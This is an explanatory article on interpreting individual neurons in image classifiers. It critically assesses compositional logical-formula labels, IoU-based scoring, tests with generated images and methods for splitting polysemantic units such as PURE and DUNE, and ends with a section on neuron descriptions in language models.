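Mu and Andreas cite the rise in unique labels, from 42 percent with one concept to 97 percent with three and 100 percent with ten, as their evidence for specialized units. These are percentages of labels, and the change is even larger when measured as a percentage of units. With one concept, each label in use applies to 2.61 units on average, so the 512 units share about 196 labels. About 82 of these labels are unique, so only 16 percent of the units have a label to themselves. With three concepts, about 94 percent do.

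Some of this change reflects real differences that a single label hides. Fifteen units have the single label pool table. With three-concept formulas, two units share pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine, and two others share pool table OR golf course OR fairway. The first formula suggests games rooms, and the second suggests flat green surfaces.

But different formulas don't always describe different behaviour. Unit 31's formula, pool table OR arcade machine OR television camera, counts as a separate label although it differs from the first of the two shared formulas in only one term. A formula with ten concepts can be unique because of terms that hardly improve its fit. For unit 15, the extra terms (among them AND NOT sink and AND NOT chest of drawers) raise the IoU only from 0.104 to 0.105.

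Units 3 and 17 show why counting unique labels is a poor test, since it can make units seem either more alike or more different than they are. With one concept, both units are labelled auditorium. With three, unit 3's formula has indoor theatre where unit 17's has conference centre. With five, only one formula in the layer belongs to more than one unit, and it joins auditorium, indoor theatre, conference centre, movie theatre and silver screen. Units 3 and 17 probably share it, because their ten-concept formulas both begin with these five concepts. The ten-concept formulas differ because the search added blackboard and lecture room for unit 3 and courtroom for unit 17.

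Judging by unique labels would make these units distinct at three concepts, identical at five and distinct again at ten, although the units never changed. Sharing a formula doesn't make them equivalent either. The ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.230 for unit 3 and 0.112 for unit 17, and their captions are "screens" and "flat areas". One could measure how specialized the units are by comparing their firing regions directly, or by testing how well each unit's formula fits the others. A formula that fitted its own unit much better than any other would be stronger evidence of specialization than a unique label.

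### Other relations and other vocabularies

Later work has added more connectives and concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* mentions formulas that include relative position. A connective such as CLOSE TO can describe a table near a sofa, which AND cannot do.

The same paper describes a method by Massidda and Bacciu that uses an ontology, a hierarchy with general terms above more specific ones. If an annotator has labelled a region "cat", the ontology implies that it also shows an animal. Such general labels could replace many lists. With a label for towers, for instance, the formula for unit 192 might shrink to one word. If the same happened for most of the 50 units with related words, the largest group of meaningful compound concepts in ResNet-18 would consist mainly of atomic concepts that the dataset didn't name.

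However, an ontology can miss connections between labels. *Open Vocabulary* used WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations, to merge related labels, but couldn't combine cushion and pillow because WordNet is incomplete. An ontology would help even less with units that respond to a visual pattern that has no name. Cradles, buses and fire escapes, for example, have similar-looking rails, but a hierarchy based on meaning wouldn't be expected to group them.

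*Open Vocabulary* also examined more specific concepts in a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart, which has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer. The vocabulary included species, colours, body shapes, parts and patterns. Unit 19 responds to several kinds of concept within one activation range, the second strongest of five. A search using labels for whole birds matched it to species and coloured birds, and a search using labels for parts matched it to specific parts of those birds. The combined vocabulary gave the highest score, but the separate searches found concepts that were left out of the combined formula because it was limited to three terms.

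This vocabulary also lists some combinations as single entries, such as "blue bird's wing". In Broden, the same idea would need a conjunction of blue and wing. Whether a unit's concept counts as atomic or compound can therefore depend on the vocabulary.

*Open Vocabulary* first described unit 1 of the scene classifier using a version of ADE20K that has no label for shops or shop windows. The best label was "trade name", meaning the lettering on a sign, with an IoU of 0.093. The images suggested that the unit responded to shops and their windows, so the researchers added those concepts and ran the search again, which returned a formula with new concepts and a higher IoU. Mu and Andreas's larger vocabulary already had a label for shop windows, and in their appendix it is the best single concept for what appears to be the same unit. Trade name comes ninth in their ten-concept formula.

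## How far can these descriptions be trusted?

A longer formula replaces a shorter one if its IoU is higher. For a poorly matched unit, very little evidence is enough to raise the IoU.

### How little a term needs

The earlier rules for OR and AND NOT terms follow from the definition of IoU. Suppose a formula has H hits and a union of U positions, so its IoU is H / U. The union contains every firing position, so only extras change its size. An OR term that adds h hits and e extras changes the IoU to (H + h) / (U + e), which is an increase exactly when h / e is higher than H / U.

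Adding an AND NOT term that removes h hits and e extras changes the score from H / U to (H − h) / (U − e). The score rises exactly when h / e is less than H / U.

At an IoU of 0.05, an OR term therefore needs more than 1 hit for every 20 extras, so the unit must fire at just under 5 percent of the positions the term adds. Unit 314's formula, operating room OR castle OR bathroom, has an IoU of 0.05, so the threshold for its last term was about the same or slightly lower. Five percent is ten times the unit's average rate of 0.5 percent, so the term has some connection with the unit. But the unit could be inactive across 95 percent of the area the term added.

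A few photographs can supply these hits, because a unit's firing positions cluster in patches. The smallest labels in Broden have ten images. If a unit fires over half of one image and nowhere in the other nine, the label has a hit rate of 5 percent and qualifies. Odd terms are therefore most likely to appear in low-scoring formulas. Unit 20 in the appendix of Mu and Andreas, captioned "houses/decks", may be an example. Its formula is house OR motel OR zen garden. The IoU is 0.036 for house alone and 0.044 for all three, so zen garden needed a hit rate of only about 4 percent.

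The search prefers the terms that raise the score most, so a term may clear the bar by a wide margin. But the final score still limits how good the fit can be. It depends on two shares, which La Rosa and colleagues call activation coverage and detection accuracy. Activation coverage is the share of the unit's firing positions that the formula covers, and detection accuracy is the share of the described positions where the unit fires. They are related to the IoU by

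1 / IoU = 1 / activation coverage + 1 / detection accuracy − 1

For unit 314, either the formula covers about 10 percent or less of the unit's strongest responses, or the unit responds strongly in about 10 percent or less of the area that the formula describes. The two shares would each be about 10 percent if they were equal, and if one is higher, the other must be lower.

Unit 483's formula, (water OR river) AND NOT blue, has better support. Its IoU is between 0.13 and 0.16, so the formula could cover about 25 percent of the positions where the unit fires, and the unit could fire at about 25 percent of the positions the formula covers. The test for adding a term was also stricter. Water alone scores 0.14, so adding river could raise the score only if the unit fired at more than 12 percent of the positions river added, about 25 times its average rate.

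Like unit 106's exclusion of football fields, the exclusion of blue is weak evidence, because it would raise the IoU even if unit 483 fired at almost 13 percent of the blue positions removed. However, any exclusion that raises the IoU removes an area where the unit fires less often than in the rest of the formula, because the IoU is always lower than the formula's ratio of hits to extras. "AND NOT blue" therefore shows that unit 483 fires less often on blue water than on other water, though it may still fire on some blue water.

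One possible correction is to subtract the overlap expected by chance. La Rosa and colleagues describe such a score from earlier work by Harth. For each image, it takes the number of hits expected if the firing positions were scattered at random, multiplies that number by an adjustable weight, and subtracts the result. A scene label covers its whole photograph, so random scattering would produce exactly as many hits as the unit does. With a weight of 1, scene labels score zero, and unit 314's list of places would drop out. Harth used the score to reduce the number of scene labels in formulas.

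### Weaker activations

The top half percent of activations may not represent the rest. To describe more of a unit's behaviour, La Rosa and colleagues developed Clustered Compositional Explanations. They collect all of a unit's non-zero activations and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide them into five ranges from weakest to strongest. For each range, they search for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches the positions where the activation falls within that range.

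They preferred clusters to fixed percentiles because a percentile boundary can split the activations for one concept, so that neither part matches it well. They used five ranges because adding more mostly repeated the same labels and lowered the scores.

La Rosa and colleagues report five measures besides IoU, because a formula can score well on one and badly on another. The table shows averages for ResNet-18. The last column uses Mu and Andreas's cut-off.

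| Measure | Meaning | Weakest range | Middle range | Strongest range | Top 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | overlap divided by union | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Activation coverage | share of the positions in the range that the formula covers | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Detection accuracy | share of the described positions with activations in the range | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
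| Sample coverage | share of the images matching the formula in which the described area includes activations in the range | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Explanation coverage | share of the images with activations in the range in which the formula covers at least some of them | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Label masking | similarity between the unit's responses to the full image and to the described parts alone | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

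The most worrying number is the explanation coverage of 0.14, which means that in 86 percent of the images where an average unit fires, its formula describes none of the firing positions.

Label masking is closer to an experiment, because it changes the input. La Rosa and colleagues hide everything that the formula doesn't describe and compare the unit's response with its response to the full image. Lengthening the formula from one concept to three lowered the similarity from 0.62 to 0.57, even though it raised the IoU. Scene labels make this test easier, because a scene label that applies to a photograph leaves all of it visible. On Pascal images, which had labels only for objects, parts and colours, three-concept formulas reached a similarity of 0.26.

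### Labels from untrained networks

The weakest activation range has the highest scores in the table, but its labels are the least informative. Most are lists of colours, such as black OR blue OR grey, or mix colours with a broad concept, as in black OR blue OR sky. The same few labels recur across many units. To test whether these units really respond to colours, La Rosa and colleagues applied their method to untrained networks, and all five ranges received labels of this kind. They call them default labels, because the search converges on them when activations are random.

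Default labels can score well simply because they cover large areas. If two unrelated masks cover a half and a third of all positions, they overlap on a sixth of them, which gives an IoU of 0.25. That would be higher than any score for units 0 to 31 in the appendix of Mu and Andreas, which uses only the top half percent of activations. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many positions the activation range includes.

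In 128 randomly chosen units of the trained ResNet-18, 93 percent of the labels for the weakest activation range were default labels. The share was 37 percent in the second range, 1 percent in the third, and zero in the two strongest. Results from DenseNet-161 show that the share depends on how close the activations are to zero. The layer that La Rosa and colleagues examined in that model has no ReLU, so activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle range, where 95 percent of the labels were default labels.

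These results support the formulas for strong activations as a group. Those formulas are clearly different from what the search returns for a random network, but a particular term, such as castle in unit 314's formula, could still be there because of a few unusual photographs.

### Does the label hold across the ranges?

For some units, the labels become more specific as the activation rises. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in narrower settings at each higher activation range. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialization. They also noticed that weaker activations tend to surround the object that the strongest ones pick out.

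The interpolation researchers use to enlarge activation maps may explain part of this pattern. It surrounds every peak with a ring of intermediate values, whatever the image shows there. A label like "sky" or "building" in a middle activation range may describe what usually surrounds the object that causes the peak, even if the unit doesn't respond to those surroundings.

Different activation ranges of unit 368 match windmills, closets and amusement parks, with no progression between the labels, so a description based on one range would be misleading about the others. The weaker ranges also matter to the network, since masking any one of the five ranges changes between 10 and 14 percent of its predictions.

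La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random units by hand and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels for all five of its activation ranges were related. About 85 percent were polysemantic by this standard, while Mu and Andreas reported 31 percent for the strongest activations. The stricter standard could account for most of the difference. If each range had an independent 31 percent chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 84 percent of units would mix them in at least one range.

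La Rosa and colleagues note that these judgements are subjective and that the figures are only an indication. Default labels are especially hard to judge. For example, it isn't clear whether black OR blue OR grey is related to streets. La Rosa and colleagues can't have counted every default label against its unit, because about 15 percent of units passed and only 7 percent had no default label in the weakest range.

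### Dependence on the probing dataset

Because every name in a formula comes from the probing dataset's annotations, Mu and Andreas warn against treating a missing concept as proof that the network doesn't encode it. One NeurIPS reviewer considered the need for annotations one of the method's main limitations and noted that the paper had no experiments with end users.

Descriptions also depend on the images used to produce them. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin tried to describe the units of a bird classifier using the photographs and annotations of ADE20K. The best matches for the strongest activations included pool table, with an IoU of 0.328, and car, with 0.22. Both scores are much higher than usual, but pool tables have nothing to do with telling birds apart, so a label can have a high IoU and still be useless for explaining the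 network.

An alternative is to take the masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can match image regions to arbitrary words. The model assigns each pixel one concept from a list that the user writes, so concepts from the same list never overlap. The user can make separate lists for species, parts and coloured parts so that AND can join concepts from different lists.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared this approach with human annotations and with a fixed-vocabulary segmentation model. They also asked 100 people to rate, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of the concepts in each formula appeared in the highlighted regions (alignment), were at the right level of detail (precision), and helped with the network's task (relevance). The IoU, activation coverage and detection accuracy in the table are for the strongest of the five ranges.

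| Network | Source of the masks | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classifier | Human annotators | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.137 | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scene classifier | Fixed-vocabulary model | 0.065 | 0.213 | 0.109 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scene classifier | Open-vocabulary model | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.139 | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
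| Bird classifier | Human annotators (ADE20K images) | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Bird classifier | Fixed-vocabulary model | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Bird classifier | Open-vocabulary model | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene classifier, the open-vocabulary masks give IoU scores at least as high as the human-annotated masks do. This doesn't prove that the resulting labels are more accurate, because the two sets of scores measure fit to different masks. If the segmentation model makes a systematic mistake, a formula can score well by matching that mistake.

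The open-vocabulary formulas have their clearest advantage in the bird classifier, where their relevance rating is 4.30. The fixed-vocabulary model scored higher on alignment, at 3.83, because it often returned labels such as "bird" or "animal", which are true of any picture of a bird. Such labels cover 67 percent of a unit's firing positions on average, but the unit fires on only 3 percent of the area they describe. People's agreement with a label is therefore weak evidence that it captures what is distinctive about a unit.

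La Rosa and Gilpin also checked how often human and model masks lead to the same concepts, using the same scene classifier, photographs and vocabulary. In the strongest range, only 56 percent of the concepts were the same. Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. Others involve concepts that often occur together. But for 19 percent of the concepts, the two versions rarely or never occurred together. Changing the annotator alone can therefore change a unit's apparent meaning.

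An open vocabulary also introduces its own errors. The segmentation model must label every pixel, so it may assign a wrong label if the right concept isn't on the list. For example, it labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Adding a concept can also change the masks of other concepts on the list. These models work best with objects, because their training uses prompts such as "a photo of a ...", and are less reliable for abstract patterns. Adding "vertical rails" to the list might therefore not be enough to describe unit 102, the rail detector.

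### Tests with generated images

Another way to check a description is to create new images that match it and see whether the unit responds. *CoSy* prompts a text-to-image model with the description, then compares the unit's average activation on the generated images with its activation on ordinary control photographs.

One of its two scores is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image. A useless description should score about 0.5. The other score is the unit's mean activation on the generated images minus its mean activation on the control images, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the control images.

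CoSy checks its test on neurons in the output layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. The correct class names had AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four networks, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random class names. So the test can distinguish a correct label from a random one, at least for simple object names.

They then tested three description methods on hidden units, including units in two scene classifiers trained on Places365. INVERT selects from annotated concepts, CLIP-Dissect uses a model that matches images to words, and MILAN generates free-text descriptions.

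| Scene classifier | INVERT (AUC) | CLIP-Dissect (AUC) | MILAN (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

INVERT has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses labels by their AUC. MILAN often gives descriptions like "white areas", which are hard to turn into a picture, so its low scores may partly reflect the image generator's limitations. In a separate comparison of the layers of a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in the early layers, where units respond to simpler features.

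*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of test part of labelling. Its method, SIEVE, first selects units that respond much more strongly to some images than to a typical one. For each unit, it crops the 20 images with the highest activations to the region that activates the unit, then sorts the crops into groups. It proposes two concepts for each group and generates images of each concept. It then measures the activation rate, which is the share of generated images that activate the unit more strongly than 99 percent of the images in the probing dataset do.

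SIEVE derived two concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", from images that strongly activate one unit in a ResNet-18. The activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so the test supports only the second. A plausible description of strongly activating images can therefore be wrong about the unit.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86 percent for SIEVE, 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect and 45 percent for Network Dissection. But SIEVE includes a verification step, which discards concepts with below-average activation rates and recalculates the mean. Without this step, its mean is 73 percent, so nearly half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from discarding those concepts. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it can leave some of a unit's behaviour undescribed.

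Network Dissection's result is encouraging for mask-based methods. Of the images generated from its labels, 45 percent activated the unit strongly, which is far above chance because only 1 percent of the images in the probing dataset pass the threshold. However, more than half of the generated images failed to activate the unit strongly.

SIEVE depends on how well the generator can imitate the images that the network normally receives. Its mean activation rate was 75 percent for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84 percent for a scene classifier. The generated pictures didn't look much like the aerial photographs.

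Neither benchmark includes the compound formulas of Mu and Andreas. INVERT can produce compound labels, but the CoSy researchers limited it to one concept. Testing compound formulas would also require a different procedure, because a prompt like "operating room or castle or bathroom" might produce an image of only one of these places, or a strange mixture. A better test of unit 314 would generate images for each term separately, as SIEVE does for its groups. For unit 483, one could compare its responses to brown rivers and to otherwise similar blue ones.

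Even then, these tests would check only whether a described concept activates the unit, not whether the description leaves something out. If unit 314 responds to all three places, "castle" alone could get an excellent score. IoU does penalise such omissions, because positions where the unit fires but the formula does not apply still count in the union.

The measures used to evaluate neuron descriptions need testing as well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two sanity checks for them and reports that many common measures fail, because their scores stay the same after drastic changes to the concept labels.

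### The case for an explicit score

Mu and Andreas defend logical formulas, arguing that they refer directly to features of the data and have an explicit measure of quality. Free-text descriptions often come from models that are hard to interpret, and earlier work found that such descriptions can include evidence that isn't in the image.

This argument is weaker now than it was in 2020 because CoSy and SIEVE can also score free-text descriptions. However, those scores depend on an image generator and the wording of its prompts. Anyone who has the network and the human-annotated masks can recalculate a formula's IoU without another model.

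Formulas also let readers measure how much each term contributes. For unit 483, they can see that the colour clause adds little. A description such as "murky water" might be more natural, but it doesn't show how much of the evidence supports "murky".

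## Does a neuron that fires for unrelated things detect one feature or several?

Unit 314 has the formula operating room OR castle OR bathroom, which doesn't show whether the unit detects one feature or three. The unit's connections to the previous layer are better evidence, because they determine what makes it fire.

### How weights produce AND, OR and AND NOT

Most neurons add a fixed number, the bias, to the weighted sum of their inputs, and ReLU then sets negative totals to zero. Two inputs, a and b, are enough to show how this produces each logical connective. Each input is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it isn't.

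| a | b | AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | OR: ReLU(a + b) | AND NOT: ReLU(a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the AND unit, the bias of −1 cancels the contribution of a single feature, so the total is positive only if both are present. In the AND NOT unit, b has a weight of −1, so it cancels a. The OR unit needs no bias, although it gives 2 instead of 1 when both features are present.

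A single unit could also compute the whole formula for unit 483, (water OR river) AND NOT blue, as ReLU(water + river − 2 × blue). The weight on blue is −2 because a position might count as both water and river, and a weight of −1 would then leave a total of 1 where blue is also present. No single ReLU unit can compute XOR, which requires responding to either feature alone but not to both. That takes two units, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and a third that adds their outputs.

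Real inputs aren't limited to 0 and 1, so these units only approximate AND and AND NOT. If a is 2 and b is 0, the AND unit outputs 1, so a strong signal from one feature can make up for the absence of the other. If a is 3 and b is 1, the AND NOT unit outputs 2. A unit wired like this would not fire on most blue water but could still fire on blue water that the previous layer detects very strongly.

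The same weights can also look like OR or AND depending on the cut-off for "firing". The OR unit outputs 1 when one feature is present and 2 when both are. With a cut-off of 1.5, only positions with both features would count as firing, so a search over formulas would return a AND b.

Real units also have far more than two inputs. Each filter in the last layer of ResNet-18 has 4,608 weights, nine for each of 512 input maps, so its response can be the sum of many small contributions that don't correspond to any logical connective.

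### Cars, dog heads and cats

In a few cases, researchers have read the combination from the weights, as Olah and colleagues did for InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. One neuron in its middle layers detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. This is roughly an AND, but Mu and Andreas's formulas can't express it because no pixel is both a window and a wheel.

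Negative weights are common in these circuits. Curve detectors, for example, have positive weights from earlier detectors of similarly oriented curves and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues credit their teammate Gabriel Goh with finding the first recurring pattern of this kind, the use of negative weights for specialization.

The circuit for dog heads combines inhibition with OR. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other at every step. Neurons at the end respond to both, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". They note that the mutual inhibition makes the circuit somewhat like XOR, and it resembles the two-unit construction above, with left and right in place of a and b. The network could have used a cruder method, detecting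 eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The separation isn't complete, because some connections bypass the two pathways.

A dog-head neuron of this kind receives two different signals, but few people would call them unrelated. Olah and colleagues call any neuron that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", and use "polysemantic" only when the cases are unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the first term to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and notes that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in the brain "mixed selectivity".

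The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars is polysemantic, meaning that it detects several unrelated features. Images generated to activate it contain parts of both. This is good evidence, since the procedure added each part only if it raised the neuron's activation. Neurons like this make circuits much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

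### Three explanations for unit 314

Unit 314 could detect one feature, as Mu and Andreas think unit 102 does with vertical rails, or several, like the cat-and-car neuron. If it does combine separate features, training may have put them together by chance or through superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

| Explanation | Inputs that make the unit fire for the three places | Further prediction |
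|---|---|---|
| One shared pattern with no label | the same for all three | The unit fires for the pattern in other places too, and stops firing if an editor removes it from a castle |
| Separate features, because neurons are scarce | different for each place | Sharing disappears when the layer has enough neurons for every feature |
| Separate features, by chance | different for each place | Some sharing remains even then |

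Lecomte et al. argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a neuron can come to represent unrelated features by chance, which they call "incidental polysemanticity". Weights are random before training, so each feature happens to correlate slightly more with one neuron than with the others. Training strengthens that correlation. If there is also pressure to keep activations sparse, that neuron ends up as the only one representing the feature. When the same neuron starts out most correlated with two features, it can end up representing both.

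Two features should fairly often start out closest to the same neuron. With m neurons, the probability of this for any given pair is 1/m. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 256 features, that is about 128 with 256 neurons and still about 8 with 4,096 neurons, even though there are then 16 neurons for every feature.

In the toy model that Lecomte et al. used, about half of these collisions last, those where the two features push the neuron in opposite directions. This limits how far the model applies to unit 314, which has a positive output for all three places. The toy inputs also contain only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron does no harm. Scenes are similar, since a photograph of a castle is rarely also a photograph of a bathroom. But when features rarely occur together, sharing does little harm whether it arises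 by chance or from a shortage of neurons, so their rare co-occurrence doesn't show which is the cause.

Widening the layer wouldn't easily show which explanation is right either. Both predict that features will share neurons less in a wider layer, and their predictions differ only once there are enough neurons for every feature. Nobody knows how many features a real scene classifier has, so we can't say how wide the layer would need to be.

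*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes two other possible causes. A network may represent features as combinations of neurons, so that a single neuron responds to parts of several features. Noise during training, such as randomly switching neurons off (dropout), may also encourage redundant copies of features, which then have to share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that mixed responses alone are not enough to identify the cause, and that labeling a layer's neurons doesn't establish how many features the layer holds.

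### Tracing the inputs one layer back

The shared-pattern explanation is easier to test, because it predicts that the same inputs drive every response. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) tested this on three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each neuron in the penultimate layer, they took the 100 images that activate it most and calculated how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to its activation on each image. The contribution is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the upper neuron's activation changes with the lower one's.

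This gives one list of contributions per image. The 100 lists should be similar if the neuron detects one feature, and fall into two groups if it detects two. PURE groups the lists with k-means and treats each group as a "virtual" neuron, without changing the network.

Many of the resulting pairs look unrelated:

- hairy dogs and mazes (neuron 2 of ResNet-50)
- printed letters and orcas (neuron 1381)
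- badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs (neuron 915)

Neuron 271 of the same network gave the opposite result. It responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, and the contributions for the two are similar. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron detects triangular shapes. CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors so that similar pictures get similar vectors, put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, so a comparison of how the images look would have classed this neuron as polysemantic. A person who saw only a list of labels might have done the same.

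K-means always returns the number of groups specified, so a split into two doesn't show that a neuron has two features. Dreyer and colleagues estimated the number of polysemantic neurons separately, by comparing CLIP distances between and within two groups of images. Splitting helped markedly for "a few hundred" of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, and they consider most of the others to have a single feature. But three of five randomly drawn neurons looked polysemantic. Five is too few to contradict the estimate, but the CLIP measure also makes mistakes in both directions. It separates the windmills from the dogs, and with only two groups it can miss a neuron with three features, such as neuron 1177.

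Splitting neurons improved them less in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-101, even though ResNet-34 has only 512 neurons in this layer, a quarter as many. This fits poorly with the idea that neurons mix features mainly because there are too few of them, since one might then expect more mixing in the narrower layer. But the networks also differ in depth and probably in how many features they learn, and Dreyer and colleagues leave the comparison for future work.

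Grouping images by contributions has an advantage over the simpler approach of grouping them by the whole layer's activity, which reflects everything in the photograph. For a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon, an airplane in one picture and a boat in another make the images seem different, even though the neuron responds to neither. Contributions include only what reaches the neuron. They can still mislead if many of the top images come from one ImageNet class. One neuron's top images included many lacewings, which looked so alike that they formed a tight group, and the grouping no longer matched the CLIP results.

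### Splitting a unit into parts that add up to it

PURE assigns each image to a virtual neuron but doesn't build one. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, replace the unit with real subunits whose outputs add up to the original. The method has four steps:

1. It collects the image positions where the unit is most active.
2. It multiplies each input by its weight at those positions, which gives the exact contribution of every unit below, and scales the results so that only their proportions matter.
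3. It groups the contributions with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself and can leave a unit whole.
4. It divides each of the unit's weights among the groups.

If one group depends on the input much more than the others do, it gets the entire weight. If no group or set of groups stands out, each group gets an equal share of the weight.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.8 on fur, 0.6 on strings and 0.2 on edges, with a bias of −0.2 (the numbers are invented), and its responses fall into two groups, dogs and violins.

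| | Fur | Strings | Edges | Bias | Output for a dog (fur 1, edges 1) | Output for a violin (strings 1, edges 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dog subunit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The subunits' values in each column add up to the original value, so their outputs add up to the original output for any input. The rest of the network therefore receives the same number as before.

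The exact sum guarantees that nothing is lost, but it isn't evidence that the parts are real, because any division of the weights, even a random one, has the same property. Bağcı and colleagues therefore compared DUNE with random splits in DINOv2, a vision model, using about eight subunits per unit.

They used two main scores, both expressed as percentages. Coherence is the average similarity between the network's representations of the 100 images that most activate a unit. Predictability is the correlation between a unit's activations on new images and the activations predicted from the single concept that fits it best.

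| Network | Coherence, original units | Coherence, subunits | Predictability, original units | Predictability, subunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, split by DUNE | 36.2 | 64.9 | 10.5 | 34.1 |
| DINOv2, split at random | 36.2 | 35.7 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k | 36.4 | 71.1 | 11.3 | 42.9 |
| SigLIP2 | 35.0 | 68.0 | 12.4 | 24.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 9.9 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

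Random splitting hardly helps, so the gain comes from grouping the right inputs. This is good evidence that many units in DINOv2 respond to different things through different inputs. Three runs on the same data also gave similar subunits, with an average similarity of 92 percent.

The result is weaker for ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the table and so the closest to the ResNet-18 that contains unit 314. Its subunits have more coherent top images than the original units, but a single concept does not predict their activations any better.

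DUNE also can't determine how many features a unit has. The number of subunits depends on the smallest group size HDBSCAN is set to accept, and Bağcı and colleagues adjusted their settings to get the total they wanted for comparisons with other methods. With about four subunits per unit, DUNE split 673 of DINOv2's 768 units (88 percent), a much larger share than the "few hundred" of 2,048 that Dreyer and colleagues report for ResNet-50. The networks are different, and so is the range of activations. In its main experiments on DINOv2, DUNE used the top 400,000 of about 2.6 million image positions for each unit, or 16 percent, whereas Mu and Andreas used the top half percent. Labels tend to change with activation strength, so a wider range is likely to give more groups.

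A more basic problem is that both methods sort a neuron's responses by which earlier units drive them, not by what they mean. The dog-head neuron receives signals for left-facing and right-facing heads from different units, so PURE or DUNE could well split it, although both parts would detect dog heads. Conversely, if a unit in the layer below already responds to both castles and bathrooms, both will reach unit 314 through the same connection and look like one feature.

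If the units in the layer below contributed to unit 314 in similar ways for castles, bathrooms and operating rooms, that would favour a shared pattern, especially if those units were themselves easy to interpret. Different contributions would count against a single shared pattern in that layer, but wouldn't show whether scarcity or chance put the features together. Mu and Andreas didn't make this comparison.

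### Several triggers in language models

Neurons in language models often seem to respond to several kinds of text. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted these triggers in three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. GPT-4o described the passages that activate each neuron and split its descriptions into single conditions. A clustering step merged conditions with similar wording. GPT-4o then rewrote each remaining description up to five times to improve its score, which is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that another model predicts from the description.

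| Model | Average triggers per neuron, across layers | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The scores show that the descriptions have some predictive value. The counts are harder to interpret, because NeuronScope groups sentences about the neuron without using the neuron's inputs. Two similarly worded conditions are enough to form a trigger.

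Some published examples look like one feature described in several ways. One Llama neuron (12085 in layer 5) responds to the name "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns in general, each category broader than the one before. Neuron 2941 responds to altered spellings, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants, which could all be cases of odd spelling.

The method can also drop one of a neuron's triggers. In GPT-4o's first description, neuron 8893 fires on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The six final descriptions are all about programming code, three of them about comments or the # symbol, and none mentions calculation.

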